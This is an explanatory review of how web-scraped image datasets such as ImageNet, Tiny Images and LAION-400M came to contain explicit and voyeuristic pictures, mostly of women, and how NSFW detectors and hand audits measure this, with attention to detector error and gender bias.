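# Sexually explicit images in web-scraped image datasets, and how far they depict women

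## How the image collections were made and what counts as explicit

Web-scraped image datasets are large sets of pictures that researchers collect automatically from websites and search engines, mainly to train software that recognises or generates images. Research on sexual content in these datasets often examines three of them. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built 80 Million Tiny Images in 2008, a group at Princeton announced ImageNet in 2009, and LAION, a network of volunteers, released LAION-400M in 2021. None of the groups asked the people in the pictures for permission. Audits since 2020 have found pornographic and voyeuristic photographs in these datasets, mostly of women.

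Pornography is common on the web, so a program that copies images from the web will collect some unless something screens it out. All three groups relied on some kind of check, but the checks mostly tested whether a picture matched its label, which a pornographic picture can do.

### ImageNet

ImageNet started from WordNet, a database of English words that a Princeton laboratory began in the mid-1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into sets (synsets), one for each meaning, and arranges them in a tree in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out to find 500 to 1,000 clean photographs for most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun synsets.

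The ImageNet team's program sent each synset's synonyms to several image search engines. A poster from ImageNet (2009) lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the team added longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches produced an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per synset, but only about one search result in ten showed the thing searched for.

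Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, then looked through batches of candidate pictures and marked the ones that matched the definition of the noun. At least ten workers voted on each picture in a first sample from every synset, and the program used their votes to set how much agreement the remaining pictures would need. For example, confirming that a picture showed a Burmese cat took more votes than confirming that it showed a cat. Independent checkers later reviewed a random selection of animal and vehicle synsets and found 99.7% of the pictures correct.

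"Correct", in that figure, means that the noun applied to the picture. A search for any noun that names underwear, a body part or a sexual insult could return explicit pictures, and WordNet has many such nouns. The workers were the only human check that could have kept these pictures out, but they were asked only whether the noun applied. A picture of a stranger in a bikini, taken with a long lens, is therefore a correct match for "bikini". The instructions also encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter or the number of objects in the scene, which adds variety but also lets in pictures of bystanders. Asking the same workers a second question, about nudity, would have caught many explicit pictures, but fewer of those taken of strangers with a long lens.

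The full ImageNet collection had grown to 14,197,122 pictures in 21,841 synsets by 2014, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Their annual recognition contest used a smaller subset, which is what many people mean by "ImageNet". Since 2012 this subset has had 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training pictures. Only three of the categories name people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But people also appear in pictures of objects, and the object categories include brassieres and swimsuits. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) cite a count that found at least one face in 17% of the pictures.

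### 80 Million Tiny Images

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman at MIT also took their nouns from WordNet, but did not use workers to check the pictures. In *80 million tiny images*, they describe sending 75,846 nouns to seven search engines, including Altavista, Google and Flickr, over eight months. Their program saved whatever came back, up to 3,000 pictures a word, and gathered 97,245,098 in all. After removing blank pictures and repeats within a word, they had 79,302,017, spread over 75,062 nouns. The nouns included slurs and sexual insults inherited from WordNet, which Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *LARGE DATASETS*, call the WordNet effect.

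The team's hardware couldn't store that many pictures at full size, so the program shrank each one to 32 by 32 pixels as it arrived. The team also had a scientific reason for choosing this size, since people in its own tests could still name the type of scene in more than 80% of colour pictures. In a hand-labelled sample of 3,526 pictures, label accuracy fell after the hundredth search result and settled at around 44%. The team judged the known cleaning methods impractical for a collection so large. About 23% of the pictures, or some 18 million, had people in them.

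So any screening was left to the search engines. Torralba more or less confirmed this in 2020, in The Register's *MIT apologizes, permanently pulls offline huge dataset that taught AI systems*, where he said the program had downloaded the pictures "using the available filters at the time". He did not specify which filters, or whether they screened for sexual content. He also conceded that the lab should have checked the pictures by hand. Shrinking the pictures to 32 pixels had made the collection possible in 2008, but it also made them very hard to inspect. MIT withdrew the dataset, saying that there were too many pictures to check by hand and that people have trouble making out what is in one at that size.

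### CLIP, text-to-image models and LAION-400M

LAION-400M has captions where the older datasets have nouns, and its main check is a piece of software, CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021.

CLIP is a pair of neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training pushes the two lists together when the picture and the text belong together, and apart when they do not. The measure of closeness is the cosine similarity,

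$$s = \frac{x \cdot t}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

where $x$ is the picture's list and $t$ is the text's. It reaches 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and sits at 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI trained CLIP on about 400 million picture-text pairs that it has not released. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), it found them by searching for texts that matched any of roughly 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs for each.

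A text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a written description, also needs a very large number of captioned pictures to learn what words look like. Outsiders who wanted to rebuild either kind of model lacked the data, and LAION set out to supply it. *PERSON-CENTRIC ANNOTATIONS OF LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) lists Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the text-to-image models that used it. ImageNet and Tiny Images had mostly served an older purpose, training and testing classifiers that label a picture with a noun, but ImageNet was also used in text-to-image work. When Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, tested their new dataset on a small copy of OpenAI's text-to-image model DALL-E, the component that encodes pictures had been trained on ImageNet.

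LAION's volunteers built the dataset from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. They went through its records of pages from 2014 to 2021 and took every picture that had alt text, the description in a page's code that screen readers read aloud to blind users. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) recount in *Multimodal datasets* that many sites leave alt text out or stuff it with search terms. Unlike Tiny Images, the dataset was not collected through search engines, so it lacked whatever protection their filters had provided.

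Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, lists what the program did next. In outline:

1. It dropped alt texts under five characters, pictures under 5 kilobytes, and repeats of the same address and text.
2. It computed the CLIP similarity of each picture and its alt text, and dropped every pair below 0.3. LAION had settled on that value by looking at examples.
3. It used CLIP again to compare each picture with a list of category words, some of them sexual, and tagged the picture "NSFW" (not safe for work), "UNSURE" or "UNLIKELY".
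4. Among pictures with either of the first two tags, it dropped those that keywords or CLIP linked to children, and then those it linked to animals.

Birhane and colleagues counted 413,871,335 pairs in the result.

The second step, CLIP filtering, removes most of the image-text pairs in datasets of this kind. For LAION's later and larger LAION-5B, *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) gives a figure of 50 billion pairs before this step, and 5.85 billion were left after it. The step removes pictures that their text fails to describe, whether or not they are explicit. A pornographic picture passes if its caption describes it frankly, while a family photograph with only a camera's file number for a caption probably does not.

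LAION could have excluded explicit pictures at the third step, at least to the extent that the tag was right. It dropped only what it suspected of being illegal and left the rest in, tagged so that users could remove it, with a warning that the dataset was uncurated and meant for research. But Conceptual Captions, an earlier and much smaller collection of alt-text pairs, excluded pictures that set off a pornography detector, as Birhane and colleagues point out, and DataComp, a later collection, removes flagged pictures and texts before CLIP filtering begins. Schuhmann defends LAION's choice on the ground that the flagged share was below 1%, though 1% of 400 million is 4 million pictures. LAION checked 3,456 pairs by hand, or roughly one in 120,000.

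### Links instead of pictures

LAION's public dataset consists of a 50-gigabyte table of web addresses, captions and tags, plus the lists of numbers that CLIP produced. It does not include the pictures, which users download with a tool that LAION supplies. Schuhmann gives "licensing issues" as the reason for leaving them out, since the pictures remain under their owners' copyright. LAION kept its own 10-terabyte copy for internal use.

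This means that an auditor can recover less of the dataset as time passes. Girrbach and colleagues downloaded it in September 2022, about a year after its release, and recovered 375,689,394 pairs, or 90.7%. That is enough for most purposes, but there is no obvious reason why explicit pictures should disappear from the web at the same rate as other pictures. If they don't, a late audit will get their share wrong even with perfect labelling. The captions and CLIP numbers survive, so an auditor can still find the record of a missing picture but can't check what it showed.

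LAION can remove an image from its dataset by deleting a line from its table, but the picture stays on the website. If the website deletes the picture, later downloads of the dataset won't include it. Neither deletion affects the copies that people have already made or the models they have trained on them. Datasets that circulate as files have the same problem. ImageNet's maintainers cut most of its categories of people in a 2021 version, but of the 65 published models that Luccioni and Crawford examined, one had used that version, although 20 of the models were newer than it.

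### Explicit, suggestive, non-consensual, illegal

Audits of these datasets do not all count the same kinds of images. Prabhu and Birhane's category of "verifiably pornographic" pictures includes up-skirt shots, voyeuristic beach photographs and exposed private parts. Each is a good reason to remove a picture from a dataset, but a total that combines them is hard to compare with totals from other audits.

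A sexually explicit image shows sexual acts or exposed genitals, or was made as pornography. A suggestive image has sexual overtones but none of those features. Pictures of swimwear and underwear are often classed as suggestive, though many have no sexual overtones. Non-sexual nudity is best treated as a separate category. The label "NSFW" tends to cover all of these without distinguishing them. The distinctions depend on an image's content, and a person can usually make them by looking at it.

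An image is non-consensual if someone took, published or reused it without the agreement of the person it shows, and the image alone is seldom enough to establish whether they agreed. Whether an image is illegal also often depends on facts, such as age, that nobody can determine with certainty from the picture. Sexual images of children are illegal nearly everywhere, but the law on other sexual images varies a great deal between countries.

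Four ordinary cases pull these properties apart.

| Image | Content | Consent | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach photograph taken secretly | Swimwear, not explicit | None at any stage | Varies with the country and with what the photographer aimed at |
| Still from an adult film whose performers agreed to it | Explicit | For filming and release, not for a dataset | Legal in many countries, banned in some |
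| Art nude | Non-sexual nudity | Usually for the sitting and for exhibition, not for a dataset | Usually legal |
| Lingerie advertisement | Underwear, often suggestive | For the campaign, not for a dataset | Usually legal |

Software that scores nudity will flag the film still but may well not flag the beach photograph, even though it is the woman on the beach who never gave consent. An audit that reports only explicit images would therefore leave her photograph out, but counting it as pornography would misdescribe the picture and arguably the woman too.

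Prabhu and Birhane count zero consensual images in every large dataset they list, including ImageNet and Tiny Images. Luccioni and Crawford call ImageNet's nude and identifiable pictures of people non-consensual by default, because nobody collected consent. They are right if the test is whether people consented to the reuse of their pictures, and the same is true of LAION-400M. But by that test, pictures of the lingerie model, the woman on the beach and millions of people in business suits are all non-consensual. To single out voyeurism, an auditor has to know whether the person agreed to the picture being taken and published, and for most pictures there is nobody to ask. LAION's table has a column for Creative Commons licences, but such a licence covers only copyright, which often belongs to the photographer, and doesn't show whether the person in the picture agreed.

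Art nudes are hard to classify. One with visible genitals meets the literal definition of "explicit", but its purpose suggests that it shouldn't count. Similar cases occur in practice. In ImageNet's "birth" category, Luccioni and Crawford found a close-up of a woman giving birth, with her vulva visible. That image may not belong in a training set, but it is not pornography, and a careful count would list such images separately.

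In its fourth step, LAION treated an image as illegal if it combined sexual content with signs of children or animals. This definition covers some of the gravest cases, but not a sexual picture of an adult woman that a former partner posted without her consent, even though posting one is a crime in many countries. Such a picture can look exactly like one she posted herself, and with a matching caption it would have passed all four steps.

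## How detectors score explicit images, and where they err

A dataset of 400 million images is too large to check by hand, so most figures for explicit content in datasets of that size come from automated detectors. A detector gives each image one or more scores, and the person running it chooses a threshold above which an image is flagged. Two auditors can run the same detector on the same dataset and report quite different shares of flagged images because they chose different thresholds or counted different scores. Either share may not be close to the actual share of explicit images.

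### What each design treats as explicit

One popular free detector sorts pictures into five classes: drawings, hentai (pornographic drawings), neutral, porn and sexy. It is a neural network trained on example pictures of each class, and it gives every new picture five scores that add up to 1. Researchers were still using it in 2026, for instance in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*.

Researchers use different rules to turn the five scores into a flag. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, flagged a picture when its porn score exceeded 0.7. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in their ImageNet audit, *Large image datasets*, added the hentai, porn and sexy scores. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, flagged a picture when its sexy score was higher than its neutral score.

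Suppose, using invented numbers, that a photograph of a woman in a bikini scores 0.55 for sexy, 0.30 for neutral, 0.10 for porn, 0.03 for drawings and 0.02 for hentai. Its porn score is far below 0.7, but its summed score is high, at 0.67, and it counts under Ghosh and Caliskan's rule. Read literally, that rule would exclude a hard-core film still that scores 0.94 for porn, 0.03 for neutral and 0.02 for sexy.

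Other detectors work on CLIP's list of numbers for a picture instead of the picture itself. LAION's "NSFW" tags were made this way, though Birhane and colleagues considered them too unreliable to filter with. Like LAION's tagging, the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion compares pictures with texts. It stores CLIP's numbers for 17 concepts, which its makers have not named, and flags and blacks out a generated picture if its numbers are too close to those for any of the concepts.

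LAION later released a different detector, a small network that takes the numbers CLIP produces for a picture and returns a score from 0 to 1. LAION trained it on about 242,000 LAION-5B pictures but has not explained how it chose them. NVIDIA's *image.classifiers.nsfw*, part of a dataset-cleaning tool, offers this detector as a measure of how likely a picture is to contain sexually explicit material.

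NudeNet draws a box around each body part it detects, with a label and a confidence score, and the user decides which labels matter. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, keep the default threshold of 0.2 and call a picture unsafe if NudeNet detects at least one part from a fixed list of explicit parts. *SHIFT* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6 but also counts bare feet, armpits and bellies.

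The results can depend more on which labels are counted than on the threshold. *ScaleErasure* (2026) reports 1,042 NudeNet detections in the output of an unmodified image generator. Of these, 711 were armpits, bellies or feet, 283 were female breasts and 3 were genitals, so the total would be badly misleading as a count of nudity. NudeNet also has separate labels for female and male breasts, so whether a bare chest counts can depend on the gender the software assigns to it. The name "NudeNet" also refers to a classifier that rates the whole picture as safe or unsafe, and several of the published tests used that classifier instead of the detector.

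Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell detection services that rate the pictures customers send in. Google returns levels such as "very likely", Microsoft returns percentages, and Amazon returns content labels such as "explicit nudity". Google and Microsoft also rate how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is, which is a much wider category than explicit. DW's *'Racy' women on Google image search* counted the pictures Google flagged as "likely racy", and its reporters checked all of them by hand before relying on the flags, which seems the right way to use such a rating.

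The newest detectors are vision-language models, which take a picture and a written instruction and answer in words. LlavaGuard, for example, follows a policy that the user can rewrite, so the policy determines what counts as a positive. Google's ShieldGemma 2 is a smaller model with set categories, including sexually explicit content. These models can be slow. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) timed LlavaGuard at 4.1 seconds a picture on one graphics card, against 7 milliseconds for Falconsai, a small conventional classifier. At those speeds, scanning 400 million pictures would take Falconsai 34 days and LlavaGuard 52 years. An auditor could spread the work over many cards, but for now such models are better suited to checking samples than to scanning whole datasets.

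Many detectors now learn from labels that other software produced. NudeNet's whole-picture classifier started from 160,000 pictures that Yahoo's detector had labelled (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024, *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*). Freepik's detector, which grades pictures as neutral, low, medium or high, learned from 100,000 synthetically labelled pictures (*Bias at the End of the Score*, 2026). Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) used vision-language models to label the pictures for their detector in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*. A detector built this way is likely to pick up the mistakes of whatever labelled its examples, so agreement between two detectors is weaker evidence than it looks.

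### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 1% of 400 million pictures are explicit, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It finds 3.6 million of the 4 million explicit pictures, but it also flags 7.92 million of the 396 million harmless ones. In total it flags 11.52 million pictures, or 2.9% of the dataset, and only 31% of the flagged pictures are explicit.

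Nothing has gone wrong with the detector here. Harmless pictures outnumber explicit ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on them swamps the correct flags. Write $\pi$ for the prevalence, $r$ for the share of explicit pictures caught (the recall) and $f$ for the share of harmless pictures flagged (the false-positive rate). The flagged share of the dataset is

$$F = \pi r + (1 - \pi) f$$

and the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is $\pi r / F$.

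An auditor who knows $r$ and $f$ can work backwards from the flagged share to the prevalence:

$$\pi = \frac{F - f}{r - f}$$

In the example this gives $(0.0288 - 0.02)/(0.9 - 0.02) = 0.01$, the correct prevalence. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-positive rate $f$. If the auditor believed that $f$ was 1% rather than 2%, the same flags would give an estimate of 2.1%. With a rate of 2.5%, the estimate would be 0.4%, less than half the correct figure.

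Raising the threshold removes false positives but makes the detector miss more explicit pictures. The rates below are again invented, but a real detector would show a similar pattern.

| Threshold | Explicit pictures caught | Harmless pictures flagged | Total flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.88 million (97%) | 23.76 million (6%) | 27.64 million (6.9%) | 14% |
| Middle | 3.60 million (90%) | 7.92 million (2%) | 11.52 million (2.9%) | 31% |
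| High | 2.80 million (70%) | 1.19 million (0.3%) | 3.99 million (1.0%) | 70% |

At the high threshold, the detector flags 1.0% of the dataset, the same as the true share of explicit pictures. The match is a coincidence, because the detector misses 1.2 million explicit pictures and wrongly flags 1.19 million harmless ones, and these errors almost cancel out. Removing the flagged pictures would still leave 1.2 million explicit ones in the dataset.

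So no threshold is correct for every use. Someone removing explicit pictures may accept many false positives, but someone counting them needs to know the rates of both false positives and false negatives, whatever the threshold. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets NudeNet's threshold at 0.8, four times the default that Ziv and Sharif kept, because lower settings produce many false positives.

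### Tests on hand-labelled pictures

Measuring $r$ and $f$ for a real detector requires labelling pictures by hand. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) used 158 keywords for unsafe content to search LAION-5B and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of them then labelled the 12,932 results as safe, unsafe or impossible to judge. The study covered eleven kinds of unsafe content, including sexual content.

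The results for sexual pictures use the F1 score, which combines recall and precision into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. On pictures from LAION-5B, GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, scored highest at 0.87, followed by the Stable Diffusion safety checker at 0.83, LAION's own detector at 0.78 and NudeNet's whole-picture classifier at 0.65. All four scored lower on AI-generated pictures, though GPT-4V only slightly.

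GPT-4V cost about $20 per thousand pictures, which would come to $8 million for LAION-400M. Its results also depended on how the prompt was worded. Its F1 score over all eleven categories was 0.61 when it was simply asked whether a picture was safe, and 0.71 when it was given a definition and told to forget its own.

Panchal and colleagues later ran newer detectors on 1,054 pictures from the same collection, 683 of them sexual and 371 harmless. The last column is calculated from the two before it and the numbers of sexual and harmless pictures.

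| Detector | Sexual pictures caught | Flags that were right | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falconsai | 41% | 91% | 7% |
| Freepik | 76% | 87% | 21% |
| NudeNet | 78% | 74% | 51% |
| LlavaGuard | 83% | 86% | 25% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 94% | 65% | 93% |

ShieldGemma 2 appears strong in the first column but very weak in the last. Because 65% of the test images were sexual, 65% of its flags would have been correct even if it had chosen images at random. Freepik's small classifier did nearly as well as LlavaGuard and ran in a fraction of the time.

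Panchal and colleagues, who reported these figures, acknowledge a conflict of interest because they work for a company with a competing detector, which scored highest. They also report an F1 score of 77% for ShieldGemma 2, much higher than the 64% its makers reported for what is supposed to be the same model on the same benchmark. They suggest that the threshold or the instruction may explain the difference.

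The precision figures are far higher than the 31% in the worked example because almost two thirds of the test pictures were sexual. If LlavaGuard had the same error rates on a dataset with 1% explicit pictures, only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

NudeNet flagged about half of the harmless pictures in this test, but it would probably do better in practice, because these pictures turned up in searches for unsafe content and are unusually hard to classify. When Panchal and colleagues ran the detectors on 11,685 pictures without any people in them, each detector, including NudeNet, flagged only about 1%. The rate for a web scrape lies somewhere in between. Neither test shows where, so an auditor has to measure the false-positive rate on a sample of the dataset in question.

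The labels are also imperfect. Qu and colleagues measured the agreement between their labellers at 0.47, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That figure covers all eleven categories, and people may agree more about sex than about, say, deception. Still, no detector can reliably score much better than the people who labelled the test images.

Newer general-purpose models also make errors. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that detectors including GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of synthetic images showing nudity or sexual content in unexpected settings.

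### Art nudes

Whether a flag on an art nude is an error depends on whether such images are considered safe. Riccio and colleagues consider them safe, so they count any flag on one as a false positive. They tested NudeNet's whole-picture classifier, OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo's detector) and Private Detector, from the dating company Bumble. The test pictures were 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit.

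The detectors flagged between 21.5% and 47.9% of the censored works, and between 7.4% and 35.8% of the WikiArt nudes. Private Detector flagged the fewest in both sets, but it also caught only 72% of the pornography, while the other two caught about 95%. It was no better at telling art from pornography, and flagged fewer images of every kind, as a detector with a higher threshold would.

NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the WikiArt nudes of women and 5.5% of those of men, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of both. All three flagged the same 81 works, of which 75 showed a woman. The collection has four times as many female nudes as male ones, so most of the 81 would probably show women even if the detectors flagged both at the same rate. Zinaida Serebriakova painted 11 of the 81, though she accounts for under 2% of the collection. Amedeo Modigliani has about as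 many nudes in the collection but only 3 among the 81. This difference suggests that a painter's style affects the score, apart from how much the picture shows.

Riccio and colleagues then trained each detector further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. All three rose above 95% on new pictures of both kinds, but they passed only about 60% of the censored contemporary works. For Private Detector, this was a large drop from 78.5%. The detectors had apparently learned to recognize WikiArt images rather than art in general.

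Comparing images with text phrases in CLIP worked better. Using five phrases for art (such as "Fine Art Nudity") and five for pornography (such as "Adult Material"), this method correctly classified 84.7% of the censored works, 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes and 82.8% of the pornography. It was more accurate than Private Detector on all three sets. It classified more of the art correctly than NudeNet did but missed more pornography, so part of that difference may only reflect a greater tendency to label any image as art.

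Qu and colleagues made the opposite assumption and judged pictures by content regardless of artistic form, so they counted it as a miss when NudeNet and LAION's detector did not flag AI-generated nudes in a painterly style. They also took 17 explicit or violent photographs from LAION-5B and made versions that looked increasingly like oil paintings. The detectors caught fewer of the images as they became more painterly.

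The two sets of results are compatible because detectors pass many painted nudes and flag many others. Auditors can't calculate a detector's error rate until they decide whether visible nudity in a painting should count as explicit, because this determines which results are mistakes.

### Pictures of women and men

So far we have assumed that $f$ is the same for all harmless pictures. If it differs between pictures of women and pictures of men, a detector's results can show a gender gap that does not exist.

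Suppose a dataset contains one million pictures of women and one million of men, and 1% of each group is explicit. A detector that catches 90% of the explicit pictures in both groups finds 9,000 of women and 9,000 of men. If it also flags 3% of the harmless pictures of women and 1% of the harmless pictures of men, it adds 29,700 false positives for women and 9,900 for men. It then flags 38,700 pictures of women and 18,900 of men in total. Someone who counted every flagged picture as explicit would report that about two thirds of the explicit pictures show women, when the true share is half.

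Leu and colleagues measured how much the rates differ in practice. They ran the five-class network, LAION's later detector and the Stable Diffusion safety checker on 11,106 pictures of people from Conceptual Captions and 11,628 from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Human labellers had already recorded the perceived gender of the people shown. Leu and colleagues treated every picture as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive.

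| Detector | Conceptual Captions, women | Conceptual Captions, men | MSCOCO, women | MSCOCO, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-class network | 1.25% | 0.21% | 0.83% | 0.24% |
| LAION's detector | 18.53% | 0.66% | 5.12% | 0.80% |
| Safety checker | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.25% | 1.24% |

All three detectors flagged women more often, but by very different margins. LAION's detector flagged harmless Conceptual Captions pictures of women 28 times as often as those of men. With those rates in place of the 3% and 1% in the example, it would flag about 192,000 pictures of women and 15,500 of men. The safety checker flagged women and men in MSCOCO at almost the same rate. The right correction for detector bias therefore depends on the detector and the pictures, so no standard amount would work for every audit.

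Women and men in these datasets may also dress and pose differently, and the audit did not match the pictures on either. Bare skin or suggestive poses, rather than gender itself, could therefore explain some of the gap. The flags would still be wrong, since a suggestive picture isn't an explicit one.

Leu and colleagues used tools that mark which parts of a picture most influence a detector's score. One of these tools covers random patches and records how the score changes. For LAION's detector, the most influential area was nearly always a face, usually a woman's. In one picture it was the face of a woman standing beside a man who was showing much more skin. The safety checker also reacted to sausages, bananas and the holes in doughnuts. The researchers selected these examples and gave no count of how common they were, but the influence of faces fits the figures for LAION's detector, which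 flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people.

All three detectors also flagged light-skinned people more often than dark-skinned people. In Conceptual Captions, LAION's detector flagged 8.4% of the pictures of light-skinned people and 1.9% of those of dark-skinned people. This evidence is weaker, because the set had only 1,048 pictures of dark-skinned people and the five-class network flagged just one of them. The results by age are more worrying, because the safety checker flagged 9.1% of the pictures of children under 15, many of them babies in nappies or without clothes, compared with 4.0% for adults aged 30 to 64.

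Commercial services show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less systematic. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through the tools of Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft's tool gave a picture of two women in underwear a raciness score of 96%, and a picture of two men in underwear 14%. Google's tool gave its highest raciness score to a US National Cancer Institute photograph demonstrating a breast examination, which Microsoft's scored 82% for "explicitly sexual" and Amazon's labelled "explicit nudity".

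The most informative test changed one thing at a time. Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists, posed bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's tool scored him below 22% for raciness. When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%. When someone held the bra next to him, it was 99%. The person stayed the same, so the bra must have raised the score. This is a narrower finding than "the tool rates women as racier", but because mostly women wear bras, the effect on pictures of women is much the same.

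The journalists chose their own photographs and did not publish error rates. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, replied that the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. Without the pictures and scores behind either claim, outsiders can't tell whether the detectors wrongly flag women more often. Flag rates alone don't help much. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Google's software rated 8% of women's modelling pictures on high-street fashion sites as racy and 16% on fast-fashion sites, compared with 2% on seven men's sites. The difference may come partly from detector error and partly from shops photographing women in more suggestive poses.

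An auditor can remove the false positives by looking at every flagged picture. In the example with a million pictures of each gender, this would take 57,600 checks and leave 9,000 explicit pictures of women and 9,000 of men. The checked counts correctly show no gap only because the detector caught 90% of the explicit pictures in both groups. If it caught 90% of those of women and 60% of those of men, the checked counts would be 9,000 and 6,000, and the detector alone would again cause the gap.

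It is unclear whether real detectors have such a gap. Leu and colleagues did not measure misses, because they had no reliable set of explicit pictures and objected on ethical grounds to downloading one. Riccio and colleagues tested on pornography but give no separate figures for women and men. The direct way to find out is to label a random sample of the pictures that a detector did not flag, but the sample would have to be large because explicit pictures are so rare among them. In the original example, 1,000 of the 961,300 unflagged pictures of women are explicit, so an auditor who looked through a thousand of them would expect to find about one.

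## Hand-checked audits of ImageNet and Tiny Images

People who check pictures by hand avoid most of a detector's mistakes, but they can only check a few thousand. ImageNet's contest subset has about 1.33 million pictures, including 50,000 that researchers use for testing. In 2019, a reporter at The Register found pornographic and voyeuristic pictures in ImageNet but did not count them systematically. The following year, Prabhu and Birhane tried to list them systematically, using a detector to choose where to look and people to decide what the pictures showed. Their paper went online in mid-2020 and appeared at WACV, a computer vision conference, in January 2021.

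The same paper covers Tiny Images, and some press reports conflated the two datasets. The paper lists individual ImageNet pictures by file name, but its evidence on Tiny Images is mostly about the words used as labels.

### Choosing five classes out of a thousand

Prabhu and Birhane averaged their summed detector score (hentai plus porn plus sexy) within each of the subset's 1,000 classes:

$$\bar{S}_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}(h_i + p_i + s_i)$$

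Here $N_c$ is the number of pictures in class $c$, and $h_i$, $p_i$ and $s_i$ are the three scores of picture $i$. The sexy score counts as much as the porn score, so a class can have a high average even if it contains no explicit pictures.

Prabhu and Birhane also used face-analysis models to estimate the gender and age of the people shown. One model scored gender from 0 (female) to 1 (male). They plotted each class's average sexual score against its average gender score, then grouped the points with affinity propagation, a clustering method that sets the number of groups from the data. One of the five resulting groups had high sexual scores and showed mostly young women. Its five classes were all women's clothes: bikinis, two kinds of one-piece swimsuit (or "maillot"), miniskirts and brassieres.

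Five volunteers, three men and two women aged 23 to 45, then looked through about 7,000 pictures for four categories: beach voyeurism, photographs taken up women's skirts, exposed private parts, and "verifiably pornographic" material. A picture was listed only if all five agreed on its category. The table shows the class averages beside the number of confirmed pictures, counted from the paper's list.

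| Class | Average sexual score | Average gender score | Average age | Beach voyeurism | Upskirt | Exposed private parts | Verifiably pornographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bikini | 0.859 | 0.18 | 24.9 | 22 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Maillot | 0.802 | 0.18 | 25.9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Maillot, tank suit | 0.769 | 0.18 | 26.7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miniskirt | 0.62 | 0.19 | 30.0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Brassiere | 0.61 | 0.16 | 25.0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
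| Shower cap, holster, kimono | 0.06 to 0.13 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

### What the volunteers confirmed

The totals don't quite match. Prabhu and Birhane give 61 pictures in their account of the survey and 62 in the "audit card" that summarises their findings, while the printed list has 60 rows. They also report 24 beach-voyeur pictures in the bikini class, but the list has 22, plus two of exposed private parts, so 24 is probably the total for the class. They don't explain the other discrepancies, which are too small to affect any conclusion.

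Even in the bikini class, the 24 confirmed pictures are under 2% of the roughly 1,330 in an average class. The class's score of 0.859 reflects how many of its pictures the detector rated as suggestive, and is a very weak indication of how many were explicit or voyeuristic.

Of the 60 pictures listed in the audit, 47 are voyeuristic shots of people on beaches or up skirts. Only about 13 would count as explicit in the strict sense, although Luccioni and Crawford cite the audit for its examples of pornography. The main finding is therefore about consent. When they propose remedies, Prabhu and Birhane likewise object to how the photographers got the pictures, but not to a dataset having a bikini class.

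The phrase "verifiably pornographic" causes some of the confusion. In the paper's abstract it seems to cover everything the volunteers found, but in the survey it is the narrowest of the four categories, limited to pictures that came with pornographic wording as well as sexual content. A pornographic picture without such wording would have been counted in another category or not at all, which may be why this one contains only three pictures.

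Voyeurism is harder to verify, since a picture alone seldom shows whether the woman in it consented. Requiring all five volunteers to agree removes the doubtful cases, but all five can still share a wrong assumption.

The volunteers listed a photograph in the kimono class because it shows exposed genitals. It turned out to be a bondage photograph by the Japanese artist Nobuyoshi Araki. Prabhu and Birhane place it on the line between erotic art and pornography, and point out that possessing a copy is a crime in some countries. It is debatable whether the photograph belongs on a list of misogynistic pictures, but it seems clearer that a university should not send it to every researcher who wants pictures of kimonos.

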